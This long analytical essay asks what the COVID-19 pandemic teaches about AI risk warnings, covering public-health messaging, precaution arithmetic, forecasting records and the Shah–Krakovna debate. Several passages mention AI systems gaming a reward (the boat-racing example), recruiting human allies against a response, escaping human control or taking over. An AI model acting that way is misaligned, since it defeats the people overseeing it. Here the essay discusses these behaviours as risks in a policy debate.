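The economist Robin Hanson makes the more general case without relying on COVID-19. In *This Time Is Always Different* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that people who feared big changes have often managed to block them in some region, and that on average this went badly for the region. He says committees that could delay a change until it seemed good have typically blocked it indefinitely. He also thinks we learn about AI mostly by using it, so a pause would teach us little.

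Katja Grace, a researcher who warns about AI, takes the other side in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of doing too little, and thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares worrying about this to refusing to let someone put out the fire on your clothes in case you never get warm again.

The earlier rule, that a precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, assumed that the precaution works perfectly. If it prevents only a fraction *e* of the expected loss, *p* × *e* × *L* has to be greater than *C*. When *L* is fifty times *C*, the threshold for *p* is 2% if the precaution works perfectly and 10% if it prevents a fifth of the loss. Macedo and Lee complain that nobody has shown *e* to be above zero for closures. Grace assumes that it is above zero for a pause in AI development,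 and if *L* is extinction then even a small *e* is enough. Her opponents therefore need to show that a pause would do nothing or make matters worse, as Bauer tries to do with his point about China and Hanson with his about learning. Neither point counts for much against a modest precaution such as letting outside evaluators into AI companies, which would stop nobody from building or learning.

The record on whether restrictions end is mixed. Most American states lifted their stay-at-home orders within about three months, which supports Grace. Drug regulation is a counterexample to Hanson, since the US Food and Drug Administration holds back each new medicine until its maker shows that it works, and then approves dozens a year. But a pause on AI could more easily outlast the reasons for it than a lockdown could, because people under lockdown knew what they were missing and pressed to get it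 back, while nobody would miss a cure that a paused AI would have found.

### The critics' own predictions

People who fear a repeat of 2020 also predict that alarm will produce hasty rules. So far, that prediction has not held up well in Washington. California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March 2020, eight days after the WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic. By contrast, eleven days after Coxon resigned, Trump promised that his government would not "hinder or stifle" the AI industry. A disaster could change policy quickly, as rising deaths did in 2020, but the warnings alone have not.

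Critics also appeal to a long record of false alarms. GZERO Media cites the scribes who smashed early printing presses, and a columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* adds that the "expert class" managed the financial crisis and the pandemic badly. But bankers, epidemiologists and AI researchers are different people, and a failure by one group is weak evidence about the others. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes in its list of panics a pundit's 2019 claim that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, and contrasts it with a COVID-19 toll of 7 million over three years. That toll counts only the deaths that countries reported, and the pundit was close to right by the WHO's estimate of the true toll.

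Failed predictions of famine are fair evidence that people exaggerate, but failed predictions of human extinction are much weaker evidence, because no one would be alive to record a correct one.

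## The view that experts lost credibility by shaping messages for effect

People who disagree about lockdowns often share the complaint that health authorities engaged in strategic messaging. Many call it paternalism, because they think officials distorted or withheld facts for people's own good. These critics argue that by the time officials needed the public to believe them about vaccines, many people had stopped listening.

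Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, has made a version of this criticism for decades. In *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long* (2022), he wrote, "Faced with a choice between truth and health, public health professionals often choose health." He thinks they try hard not to lie but knowingly mislead people on some points. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* makes the milder argument that officials may sometimes be right to persuade people, provided they are open about their reasons and do not distort the evidence.

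Officials may also change their advice for innocent reasons, such as learning something new or finding that they misread the evidence they already had. The charge of strategic messaging applies only if the speaker told the public something different from what they believed at the time. Private messages and later admissions are the best evidence of this, and the best-known COVID-19 cases differ considerably in how much such evidence exists.

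### The advice against masks

On 27 February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised healthy people against wearing masks. Two days later the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying them. Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks* quotes the tweet, in which Adams wrote that masks were "NOT effective" for the general public, and that a shortage among health workers would put everyone at risk. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, director of the government's infectious disease institute, told 60 Minutes there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". He said masks might block some droplets but protected people less than they thought, and that wearers tended to touch their faces more. He also openly cited supply, saying that public buying could leave too few masks for those who really needed them (CBS News, 2020).

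The CDC reversed its mask advice on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* cited recent studies showing that many infected people have no symptoms and that others spread the virus before they feel ill, so even healthy-looking people had reason to wear a mask. The usual defence of Fauci, including in *The Facts About Fauci and Masks* (2021), is that the advice changed because of this new evidence. The dates mostly support that defence. Two of the seven studies the CDC listed came out in the week before the change, though the earliest, on a German cluster of cases, had appeared at the end of January.

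A private email also supports the defence. On 5 February Fauci told Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, that a drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus" and advised her not to wear one on a trip. In *A social media post using old Fauci email*, Kertscher (2021) rated as false the claim that this message showed officials had lied. If anything, it shows the opposite, since Fauci gave someone he knew the same advice he gave the public. But the email is weak evidence of what he believed by late March.

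In June Fauci changed his emphasis, telling the financial news site TheStreet that "masks work" and that public health experts had worried in the early weeks about a severe shortage of protective equipment, according to The Hill's *Fauci*. He gave this as a reason for the earlier advice but did not say he had known masks worked when he gave that advice, though Mediaite's headline treated his remarks as a confession. On 1 July he told NPR that the mixed message was "well meant" but "detrimental" (WNYC's *Fauci*).

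Gizmodo argued that he could have said that masks worked and that nurses needed them first, but that assumes he knew they worked. The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) reported in June that no large randomised trial had yet tested mask-wearing by the general public in a pandemic, although laboratory studies showed that masks block some particles and trials supported their use in hospitals. An accurate tweet in February would have said that nobody knew how much masks helped shoppers. Saying they were "NOT effective" went far beyond that, and the shortage gave officials a motive to say it. But the shortage can't explain why they didn't suggest scarves or homemade masks, which no hospital wanted. Most likely, they doubted cloth would help, and new evidence changed their minds. The supply problem probably made them sound surer than they were.

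### "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne"

Health agencies distinguished three ways the virus might spread, each calling for different precautions. Washing hands helps against spread on surfaces, keeping a distance helps against large droplets that fall quickly, and ventilation and better masks help against aerosols, which are tiny particles that hang in the air.

On 11 February 2020 the WHO's director-general told a press conference that the virus was airborne, then corrected himself and said he had used "the military word". The WHO also advises on biological weapons, where officials treat an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until evidence shows otherwise. On 28 March the WHO tweeted the denial quoted above. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline from the journal Nature, traces how the WHO slowly changed its position. In July 2020 the WHO accepted that it could not rule out aerosol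 spread in crowded indoor spaces, and in October it accepted that such spread did occur. It did not call the virus airborne again until 23 December 2021, almost 21 months after the tweet.

New evidence explains little of the WHO's delay in acknowledging airborne spread. In a 2022 interview reposted by Medical Brief, Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's departing chief scientist, admitted that it should have done so much earlier "based on the available evidence". CIDRAP, a news service on infectious disease, reported that a large group of experts wrote in the journal Clinical Infectious Diseases that they had warned the WHO about airborne spread at the start of the pandemic and waited three months for it to acknowledge their concerns.

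Experts' misreading of the science explains more than any shaping of messages for effect. Textbooks classed particles above 5 or 10 micrometres as droplets that land within a metre or two, and only smaller ones as aerosols. *How did we get here* argues that these thresholds contradict the physics of the cloud a person breathes out. Specialists who trusted the thresholds could take infection at close range as proof that droplets were spreading the virus, though aerosols are also most concentrated near the person exhaling them.

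Sandman suspects that the effect on the public mattered as well. People find a virus that drifts around a room much more frightening than one they can wash off, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic had turned out so mild that European politicians accused the WHO of promoting a "fake pandemic" to sell vaccines. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, officials inspecting outbreaks in newly affected countries were wearing scarce hazmat suits, and the WHO tweeted partly to counter such caution. Sandman is inferring motives from outside, and some of the other reasons he gives are more innocent. He notes, for example, that the WHO sees its job as certifying what most experts think, so it is bound to lag when knowledge moves quickly. May Chu, an epidemiologist, similarly told Nature in *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022) that the WHO is conservative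 because it wants to avoid publishing things that later prove wrong.

That would justify saying nothing, or saying that nobody knew yet, but not a tweet beginning with "FACT". Sandman would have accepted "So far, most experts tentatively believe". His wife and colleague Jody Lanard drafted six guidelines on outbreak communication for the WHO in 2005. Member states adopted five and refused the sixth, which told officials to acknowledge mistakes and apologise for them.

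The error probably did practical harm. Nogrady (2024) reports that early advice concentrated on cleaning surfaces, handwashing and distancing rather than on masks and ventilation. Swaminathan replied that the WHO had mentioned both, though not forcefully.

### The June 2020 letter on protests

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, huge crowds marched in American cities that still restricted gatherings. In early June, more than a thousand health professionals and others signed an open letter started by infectious disease specialists at the University of Washington. The signatories wrote that they did not condemn the marches as risky for COVID-19 transmission, and supported them as vital to the health of Black Americans. They asked marchers to wear masks and keep their distance. They added that this was not a permissive stance on all gatherings, particularly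 protests against stay-at-home orders.

Evidence was growing by then that the virus spread less easily outdoors, but this applied to outdoor protests for any cause. The signatories' real reason was their judgement that racism also kills people and that opposing it was worth some added infections. They stated this openly, so the letter is not a case of officials hiding their beliefs. Critics object that the signatories weighed the virus against another good, which Macedo and Lee say parents and shopkeepers had no chance to do, and that they did so with the authority of experts in infection. Knowing more about how a virus spreads in a crowd does not make someone a better judge of whether a march matters more than a funeral.

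The marches seem not to have caused the surge that many people feared, though the signatories could not have known that when they signed. The economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues compared large American cities with and without protests and found no clear rise in cases over the following weeks, partly because other residents stayed home more.

### Fauci's herd-immunity threshold

A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that each infected person infects fewer than one other, and outbreaks die out. If an infected person in a population with no immunity infects *R* others on average, and a vaccine prevents a fraction *E* of infections, the share of people who need vaccinating is

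(1 − 1/*R*) ÷ *E*.

With *R* = 3 and *E* = 0.95, the share of people who must be vaccinated for herd immunity is 70%. With *R* = 4 it is 79%, and with *R* = 5 it is 84%. In December 2020 nobody knew *R* precisely, or how well the vaccines stopped infection as opposed to illness, so any estimate from 70% to 85% was defensible.

Early in the pandemic, Fauci usually estimated that herd immunity would require 60–70% of people to be immune. He later raised the estimate to 70–75%, and by mid-December 2020 to as much as 85%. On 24 December he told The New York Times that he had given a lower figure when polls showed only about half of Americans were willing to take a vaccine, and that when willingness rose he thought "I can nudge this up a bit". He also said that nobody really knew the number and that he believed it was between 70% and 90%.

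This is the clearest case of a chosen message, because Fauci admitted it. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* uses it as an example of a health leader strategically misrepresenting his beliefs rather than being mistaken about the science. Each figure he gave for the herd immunity threshold was plausible, but he deceived people by presenting a figure as his best estimate when he had chosen it partly from polls. He could have given the whole range, which would have discouraged some people. A new, more contagious variant was also raising the true threshold that month, so an honest speaker might have raised the figure at about the same time, and listeners could not have told the difference. By November 2021, Fauci was calling herd immunity a "moving target" because protection wanes, in remarks transcribed by Rev (2021).

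### Claims that vaccinated people do not spread the virus

On 29 March 2021, CDC director Rochelle Walensky said on MSNBC that the agency's data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The CDC had just published a study of nearly 4,000 health care and other essential workers, in which two doses cut infections by about 90%. That is an excellent result, but it still leaves about 10 infections for every 100 in an unvaccinated group of the same size. The CDC qualified her remark within days. In May it told vaccinated people they could go without masks in most settings, and Fauci called a vaccinated person a "dead end" for the virus.

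In late July, as the Delta variant spread, the CDC reported that vaccinated people infected in an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, carried about as much virus as infected unvaccinated people. It again advised vaccinated people to wear masks indoors where the virus was spreading fast. Days earlier, President Biden had told a television audience, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations."

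Walensky overstated a real finding, and then the virus changed. Biden's promise was false when he made it. Critics suspect that officials exaggerated to encourage vaccination. Deborah Birx, who had coordinated the Trump administration's response, said in 2022 that "we overplayed the vaccines", but she had left government before Walensky spoke, so her remark is weak evidence of what Walensky or Biden believed.

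### What people posted when the mask advice changed

Two studies looked at how people reacted online. Ramjee, Pollack and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic*, collected about 1.1 million American tweets about masks from the months around the April 2020 reversal of mask advice, and about 320,000 from the weeks around its relaxation in May 2021. They compared these with equal numbers of tweets about COVID-19 that didn't mention masks. Software scored each tweet as positive, negative or neutral and counted words associated with emotions such as trust. The researchers then tested whether the trend in these measures shifted on the day the advice changed.

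The share of negative mask tweets rose after both changes in the CDC's advice, by 3.4 percentage points immediately after the one in 2021. Trust words became less common relative to the earlier trend. The authors conclude that people responded with less trust both when the CDC recommended masks and when it relaxed the advice. Their figures for April 2020 may show only that trust stopped rising, not that it fell. The trust score had been rising by 0.004 a day, and the change afterwards was −0.004, a number that in this method usually measures the change in slope rather than the new slope.

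Laurent-Simpson (2023), in *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*, read 1,042 posts on the CDC's Facebook page from 3 to 7 April 2020. One was the CDC's announcement of its new advice on cloth masks, and the rest were by users responding to the advice or to each other. She had expected the distrust to come from people who never meant to wear a mask, but much of it came from people who were willing to wear one or already did. In 74 posts users were angry that the CDC had contradicted itself, and in 55 they thought it had waited too long. The CDC could not have satisfied these users and also those in another 72 posts, who called its advice a lie because they thought cloth masks were useless and that officials were recommending them to keep people away from better ones.

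Neither study can show that the reversal reduced trust among Americans generally. Twitter users are younger, richer and better educated than average, and Laurent-Simpson notes that a few people write most of what appears on social media. The posts she studied all date from after the change, so they cannot be compared with earlier ones. Word counts do not reveal whether a tweet expresses trust in the CDC, in masks or in a neighbour. Other events on the same day may also have affected trust. When Trump announced the new recommendation, he added "I won't be doing it personally", according to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*. People did change their behaviour, however. Surveys that Laurent-Simpson cites found 62% of Americans wearing face coverings within days of the announcement and 76% a month later.

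### When a chosen message costs belief

Critics of strategic messaging argue that it gains compliance once but makes people less likely to believe later messages. Suppose a listener thinks a precaution is equally likely to work or not. She expects an official to say "it doesn't work" 90% of the time when it doesn't and 10% of the time when it does, so hearing this lowers her estimate that it works from 50% to 10%. If she learns that in a shortage the official would say it 60% of the time even if the precaution worked, the same words lower her estimate only to 40%. The official has lost most of his ability to inform her, even when he is telling the truth.

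A misleading message damages credibility only if the listener finds out. Let *g* be the compliance the message gains, *q* the chance of discovery, *n* the number of later messages that depend on being believed, and *d* the compliance lost on each after discovery. The message raises total compliance only if *g* is greater than *q* × *n* × *d*. If it gains 10 percentage points and discovery would reduce compliance by 2 points on each of 20 later messages, it raises total compliance only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. The gain is also smaller than it looks if a candid message would have worked nearly as well, which researchers have since tested in randomised experiments.

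An official who fears that hospitals will run out of masks within a week can reasonably assign *g* a very high value. But Fauci was on television almost daily and later explained his reasons to reporters, so *q* was close to 1.

Experts can lose credibility even if no one has discovered a deception, because people only have to believe that someone misled them. The Facebook users accused the CDC of lying two months before Fauci talked to TheStreet. An honest official who reverses overconfident advice can lose as much trust as a dishonest one. In polls that Ramjee and colleagues cite, trust in the CDC fell from 71% in 2017 to 50% in 2022, but we can't tell from polls alone how much of the drop came from deception and how much from honest mistakes.

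### Hidden fears and exaggerated ones in AI

People who warn about AI face both parts of this criticism. Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of softening their fears for the press, and Shumer admitted giving friends a politer version of his own fears. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, complained about the same habit in a June 2025 essay called *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people to state what they actually believe "loudly and often". He thought listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they learn to dismiss a fear when the speaker sounds embarrassed by it.

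These accounts come from insiders and don't compare private statements with public ones, and not everyone has the habit. Amodei said publicly in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and by the autumn of 2026 Hubinger, Shlegeris and Jurkovic had all published figures. It would be unfair to accuse any of them of hiding a number, although "really, really badly" could describe many different outcomes.

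Leading with harms that an audience already accepts is harder to judge. An advocate whose main fear is losing control of AI may talk to a lawmaker mostly about engineered viruses, which isn't lying if the advocate believes in both dangers. But the lawmaker may pass a law on screening orders for synthetic DNA and think the matter settled, and will feel used on learning that the advocate cared more about something else. The tactic can also backfire immediately, as it did when Coxon gave a virus and a hacking spree as examples and GZERO's commentator replied that neither would end civilisation. Coxon may have chosen them because they were easier to describe, in which case he was trying to explain rather than to manage his audience.

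The opposite accusation is that companies exaggerate. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they govern. The next month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate freely available rival models. He was responding to the company's report that hackers had used its model for espionage. Dame Wendy Hall's suspicion of marketing before the share sales was milder.

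Sacks and Coxon cannot both be right about the same people at the same time. If executives exaggerate for gain, their private fears should be smaller than their public ones, but Coxon, who worked among them, reported that their private fears were larger. Sacks and LeCun offered a motive for exaggerating, which isn't evidence that the executives' statements differed from their beliefs. Coxon's testimony has limits too. He could be wrong about his colleagues' private views, and even if he is right, a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still write rules that hurt its rivals. Internal messages from the months before each public warning would be much better evidence, as Fauci's emails were.

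If AI companies shape their messages for effect, evidence of it is likely to emerge. They employ thousands of people, some of whom resign and post their reasons, and many researchers have argued about their probability estimates online for years. Exaggerated warnings about the near future can also be exposed when the date passes. Shlegeris put the chance of severe disruption or death within a year at "maybe 20%." If he is right, there is about an 80% chance that neither happens by late 2027. Readers who remember only the alarm may then decide that he misled them, even though he gave the number.

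## The view that a pandemic is a poor model for AI

People who hold the other three views disagree about what went wrong in 2020, but all assume that the answer applies to AI. Some who doubt this think AI is very dangerous, and others think the danger is exaggerated. They point out that a pandemic differs from an AI catastrophe in features the comparison relies on, such as how fast the danger grows and whether anyone can stop it from starting.

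### Shah's reply to Krakovna

Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* argued that institutions that made poor use of the pandemic's warnings might well do the same with warnings about AI. Several readers commented on the essay in June 2020. The most detailed reply came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter. He agreed that governments had done worse than they could have in the pandemic, but did not expect the same failure with a slow AI takeoff.

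One of Shah's reasons was that the pandemic brought problems nobody had practised solving. In an ordinary epidemic, a country short of masks can buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 every country needed them. He expected the causes of misalignment in AI to stay much the same as systems grow stronger, even though the effects would become far worse. If so, researchers can study the causes while the stakes are still low.

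Shah gave the example of an AI trained on the score of a boat-racing game, which learned to circle for turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. If the problem is described as a quirk of one game, solving it teaches us almost nothing about stronger systems. If it is described as AI systems sometimes not doing what benefits people, solving it means solving alignment altogether. Shah thought the useful description was somewhere between these extremes, but he and one reader could not agree where. The reader expected disaster if people only fixed problems after meeting them.

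Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely surprising" that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI than from a virus. He also denied that novelty explained the failures of 2020. American regulators had held up new tests, hospitals had been slow to reuse protective equipment when a shortage was obviously coming, and governments had waited about three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic showed that they needed to hurry. Krakovna added that anyone who expected a global respiratory pandemic could have predicted the shortage of masks. Shah conceded that novelty could not excuse governments, since they had failed even at problems they already understood, but he kept his other two objections.

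The first of these was about time. Most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. Shah considered this too slow for a virus but more than fast enough for AI if a slow takeoff leaves several years for the main decisions. AI task lengths double much more slowly than COVID-19 cases did, which supports him. But Shah also acknowledged that AI may never produce the sense of crisis that made governments act in two months, and that a warning sign may lead them to act on something other than the main danger. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support this concern. Politicians had "fallen over each other" to propose AI laws by the end of September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), but proposing laws is a much weaker response than closing schools, as governments did in the pandemic.

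Shah's other objection was that people can prevent AI harm before it starts. Companies choose whether to deploy an AI system, but people can't stop every new virus from emerging, so governments mostly limit the damage afterwards. He therefore argued that the fair comparison is with efforts to prevent pandemics, and he was not sure that civilisation had done badly at that, given what people knew before COVID-19. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some outbreaks too, by having less contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by making laboratories safer. Shah accepted this but thought such measures could only make outbreaks rarer.

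Shah's point about prevention is the strongest of his three, though it depends on every company holding back. Arnold expected some AI companies to be as careful as New Zealand and Singapore had been with the virus, and others to lack the political will. New Zealand could protect its people by closing its border, but if a careless AI company builds a system that escapes human control, the staff of its careful rivals are in as much danger as everyone else. Shah was more hopeful about coordination. He was willing to defend the claim that the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff was below 80%, and probably below 50%, simply because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible.

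### Whether AI would surprise people as the virus did

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, thought the pandemic was closer to a fast takeoff than a slow one. The virus was dormant until early 2020 and then suddenly mattered everywhere, whereas in a slow takeoff AI systems improve gradually worldwide. He also expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars, but the virus's effects were not obvious because it took months of careful analysis to show that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu, and most of the people it killed were old.

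Another reader answered that there had been warnings of the virus, because swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all appeared in the previous two decades. Krakovna accepted Barnett's point that epidemics do not grow steadily more severe, but she doubted that seeing AI at work would make people fear what came next. She wrote that even with a robot in every home, some people would say that theirs wasn't trying to take over the world, so the worries must be overblown. Six years later, it looks as if people have noticed AI, as Barnett expected, but still disagree about whether it is dangerous, as Krakovna expected.

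Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He predicted that AI risk would become politicised, and that a dangerous AI could easily find human "allies" to help it prevent an effective response. He therefore thought better institutions would require large reforms to democratic politics, since someone would already have made any easy ones. Krakovna agreed that improving institutions is hard. She thought powerful but not fully general AI might help during a slow takeoff, though she was unsure how well.

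Dai's warning applies even if AI doesn't spread like a virus. It requires only a political system that turns dangers into partisan issues and an AI that can deliberately recruit supporters, which no virus can do. People can also sincerely defend an AI product because they profit from it or like using it, so his prediction could come true without any scheming by an AI.

### What happens to exponential curves

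Coogan, who presents the technology show TBPN, objected to Shumer's February 2026 essay. He argued that COVID-19 infections followed a logistic curve, which starts like exponential growth but flattens as it nears a ceiling, in this case when the virus ran out of people to infect. He thought AI had far more room to grow, but expected daily life to change in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust between them.

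His mathematics is correct but would not have helped anyone in the early weeks. In a country of 60 million people with 100 infections that double every three days, exponential growth gives 102,400 infections after 30 days and the logistic curve gives about 102,200. The curves differ greatly only after about 58 days, when the exponential curve reaches the whole population and the logistic curve reaches half of it. A warning based on the early figures would have been just as urgent under either curve.

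Coogan was more persuasive about who would be affected. Almost anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone, but patients still want a human surgeon, and parents won't leave their children with a humanoid robot. He saw little reason for people whose work is far from software to change their lives that month.

An essay in The New York Times in September 2026, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed, made a better argument about the curve. The essayist pointed out that infections did not grow exponentially for long, and mostly credited precautions. If each infected person infects three others and nobody takes precautions, new infections keep rising until about two-thirds of people are immune. Only about a third of Americans had been infected when vaccination began in December 2020, and the blood-donor study that Gaffney relied on implies even fewer. The essayist thought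 the pandemic was the first time that vaccination had outrun the global spread of a new infectious disease.

The same history therefore gives some encouragement to people who warn about AI. The pandemic slowed partly because people changed their behaviour, whether or not governments ordered them to, and a forecast that ignores such reactions will usually be too high. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* reports an extreme example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated from population trends that humanity would crush itself to death on 13 November 2026, but growth slowed within a decade or so as families had fewer children.

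### Good forecasts of code, poor ones of the economy

The Times essayist also compared AI forecasts with what happened. Forecasters did well on systems with fixed rules, such as programming and mathematics, and were sometimes too cautious. In 2024 they did not expect AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before 2035. By September 2026 an AI system had produced a claimed solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though mathematicians were still disputing it.

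Forecasts about the rest of the world did much worse. Ten years after Hinton warned that AI would end radiology as a profession, the United States has more radiologists than ever. Amodei said in 2025 that unemployment might reach 20% within a few years, but the essayist put it at record lows. Aschenbrenner suggested that AI could bring economic growth of 30% a year this decade, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a prediction that implies about 50%. The American economy was growing by less than 2% in 2026. At that rate it would take more than 35 years to double, compared with about 20 months at 50%.

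Of these forecasts, only Hinton's has had a decade to come true, so the others may still prove right. Aschenbrenner's record also complicates the essayist's rule. His growth forecast has been far too high so far, but as Matthews noted, his forecast of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026 was too low. Forecasters have predicted companies' spending on AI better than its economic benefits.

If the rule holds, some catastrophes are more plausible than others. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet concerns software, where forecasters have tended to be right or too cautious. Forecasts have run too high in the areas that an engineered virus or a lasting takeover would depend on. The virus would require laboratory work, and the takeover would have to overcome armies, courts and power stations run by people.

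Nicolle Weeks, who directs AI communications at the insurer Manulife and writes a newsletter about AI and work, made a similar case against Shumer in *Fact checking AI claims*. She argued that COVID-19 was a biological event that forced everyone to respond at once, while companies adopt technology slowly. Morgan Stanley took 24 months to take an AI assistant for its financial advisers from pilot to full release. In a survey of chief executives by the consultancy PwC, 56% of companies investing in AI reported no return. Like Altman's remark about inertia, these figures count mainly against Shumer's forecast of job losses.

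Weeks also explained why the comparison persuades people. It reminds readers that they were wrong to doubt the virus, so doubting the next warning feels like "dangerous denial". But readers remember February 2020 because the warnings then were justified, and few remember false alarms.

### Differences between the two hazards

| Feature | Pandemic | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases | many, including influenza in 1918 | none |
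| What scientists can measure early | infections, hospital admissions and deaths | what AI models can do |
| Origin | usually an animal virus, though a laboratory accident is possible | a product that companies choose to build |
| Who gives the warning | mostly doctors and epidemiologists | often the people building the technology |
| Reaction to precautions | the virus evolves but cannot plan | a capable system might anticipate them |
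| What one careful country or company can do | protect its own people for a while | little, if a careless rival goes ahead |
| Natural ceiling | the number of people left to infect | unknown |

Without earlier cases, experts lack a shared basis for judgement. Witt (2025), in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, contrasted epidemiologists, who agree that a pandemic could happen, with AI researchers, who still disagree about which dangers are real after a decade of debate. Michael Vermeer of RAND told the Los Angeles Times that predictions of extinction are better understood as "prophecies" than as forecasts, because they all involve assumptions that nobody can test. He is right about complete extinction scenarios, though he and his colleagues have shown that researchers can test parts of them.

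The public has difficulty imagining the harm that loss of control over AI could cause. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can now build things whose consequences they cannot imagine. The harm of a pandemic is visible in hospitals and morgues, and in February 2020 a sceptic could watch film of hospitals in Wuhan. But the public hears about loss of control over AI in terms of probabilities and model behaviour.

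People who warn about AI have also often helped build it, unlike most people who warn about pandemics. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and researchers have since resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings. According to Fortune (2026), Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Builders know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they also have something to sell, and some speakers at the Vienna conference worried that warnings about AI advertise its power. A copy of Anthropic's share prospectus that leaked in September included a warning about "existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing, since companies list risks partly because investors may sue over any they leave out.

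Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make a technology must know best about its dangers. Knowing how to train a model helps someone judge what the next one will be able to do, but it helps much less in judging whether a government would notice an attack or how hard it is to grow a virus. The expertise of the infectious disease specialists who signed the June 2020 letter on protests was limited in the same way when they weighed the marches against other goods.

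Unlike epidemiologists, AI developers can also stop creating the danger they warn about. So the public can reasonably ask a chief executive who warns of extinction why his company keeps building AI. Amodei answers that one company stopping alone would achieve little, and that the industry should slow down together. Virologists faced a similar question about COVID-19 only from people who suspected that the virus came from a laboratory.

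### Which lessons depend on the hazards being alike

One way to sort the lessons is to replace the virus with a different kind of hazard, such as a chemical leak into a city's water supply, and see which lessons still make sense. Officials would still be wrong to declare the water safe when nobody had tested it, or to choose a safety threshold based on opinion polls. These lessons about trust depend on how people react to officials who mislead them or sound too sure, so they should apply to AI whatever AI turns out to be like.

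The lesson that a week's delay multiplies the damage fivefold does not carry over to AI, because it depends on how fast infections doubled. Krakovna's more general lesson, that institutions wait too long, carries over better because many of the same governments would have to act on AI. But Shah's point about prevention means their task would be different.

It is less clear whether the lessons about revised guidance and partisanship apply to AI. Health agencies changed their advice within weeks as new evidence arrived. Someone warning about AI may repeat the same message for ten years without any event that settles it, so they are less likely to contradict themselves but more likely to bore people. Parties and prominent politicians are enough to make an issue partisan, but lockdowns also gave almost every voter a personal reason to be angry. A pause in training the largest models would at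 first burden only a few companies and their investors, so party division might come more slowly, or start with donors instead of voters.

COVID-19 also affects AI warnings even if AI is nothing like a virus. People now hearing about AI lived through the pandemic, and many have already decided whether experts misled them then. Bauer and Lind could expect readers to know what they meant by a COVID panic.

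The preparedness paradox could be worse with AI because an averted danger could be even harder to recognise. Anyone who doubted the closures of spring 2020 could look at the hospitals of northern Italy to see what the virus did when it spread unchecked. If companies and governments prevent an AI catastrophe in the way Shah hoped, there will be no comparable example of the harm they averted.

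## Why warnings before and during early 2020 led to little preparation

Governments and health agencies rehearsed a pandemic several times in the years before COVID-19, and participants recorded the problems they expected, many of which later occurred. The reasons these warnings changed so little matter to anyone who hopes that an accurate warning about AI will be enough.

### What the warnings asked for

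In October 2016 about 950 British officials, health workers and emergency planners took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with such a pandemic, and drew 22 lessons, including the need for a way to expand social care quickly. The government did not publish the report on the exercise until October 2020.

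The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a larger series of exercises, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, air travellers carried a new influenza out of China, and the WHO declared a pandemic 47 days after the first American case. By then officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to a New York Times report that Political Wire (2020) quoted.

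HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) gives the officials' findings. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no means of assigning tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified the virus, but it did not have the money. American factories could not make enough N95 masks, the close-fitting kind that hospitals use, and the country could not import the rest because world production would also fall short. HHS had described the worldwide mask shortage months before it happened, though Rohin Shah later gave it as an example of a problem nobody had practised solving.

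Event 201, a one-day exercise in New York on 18 October 2019, resembled COVID-19 even more closely. Its organisers, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, simulated a pandemic in which a fictional coronavirus killed 65 million people in 18 months. They asked governments and companies to plan together for shared stockpiles and for keeping trade and travel going.

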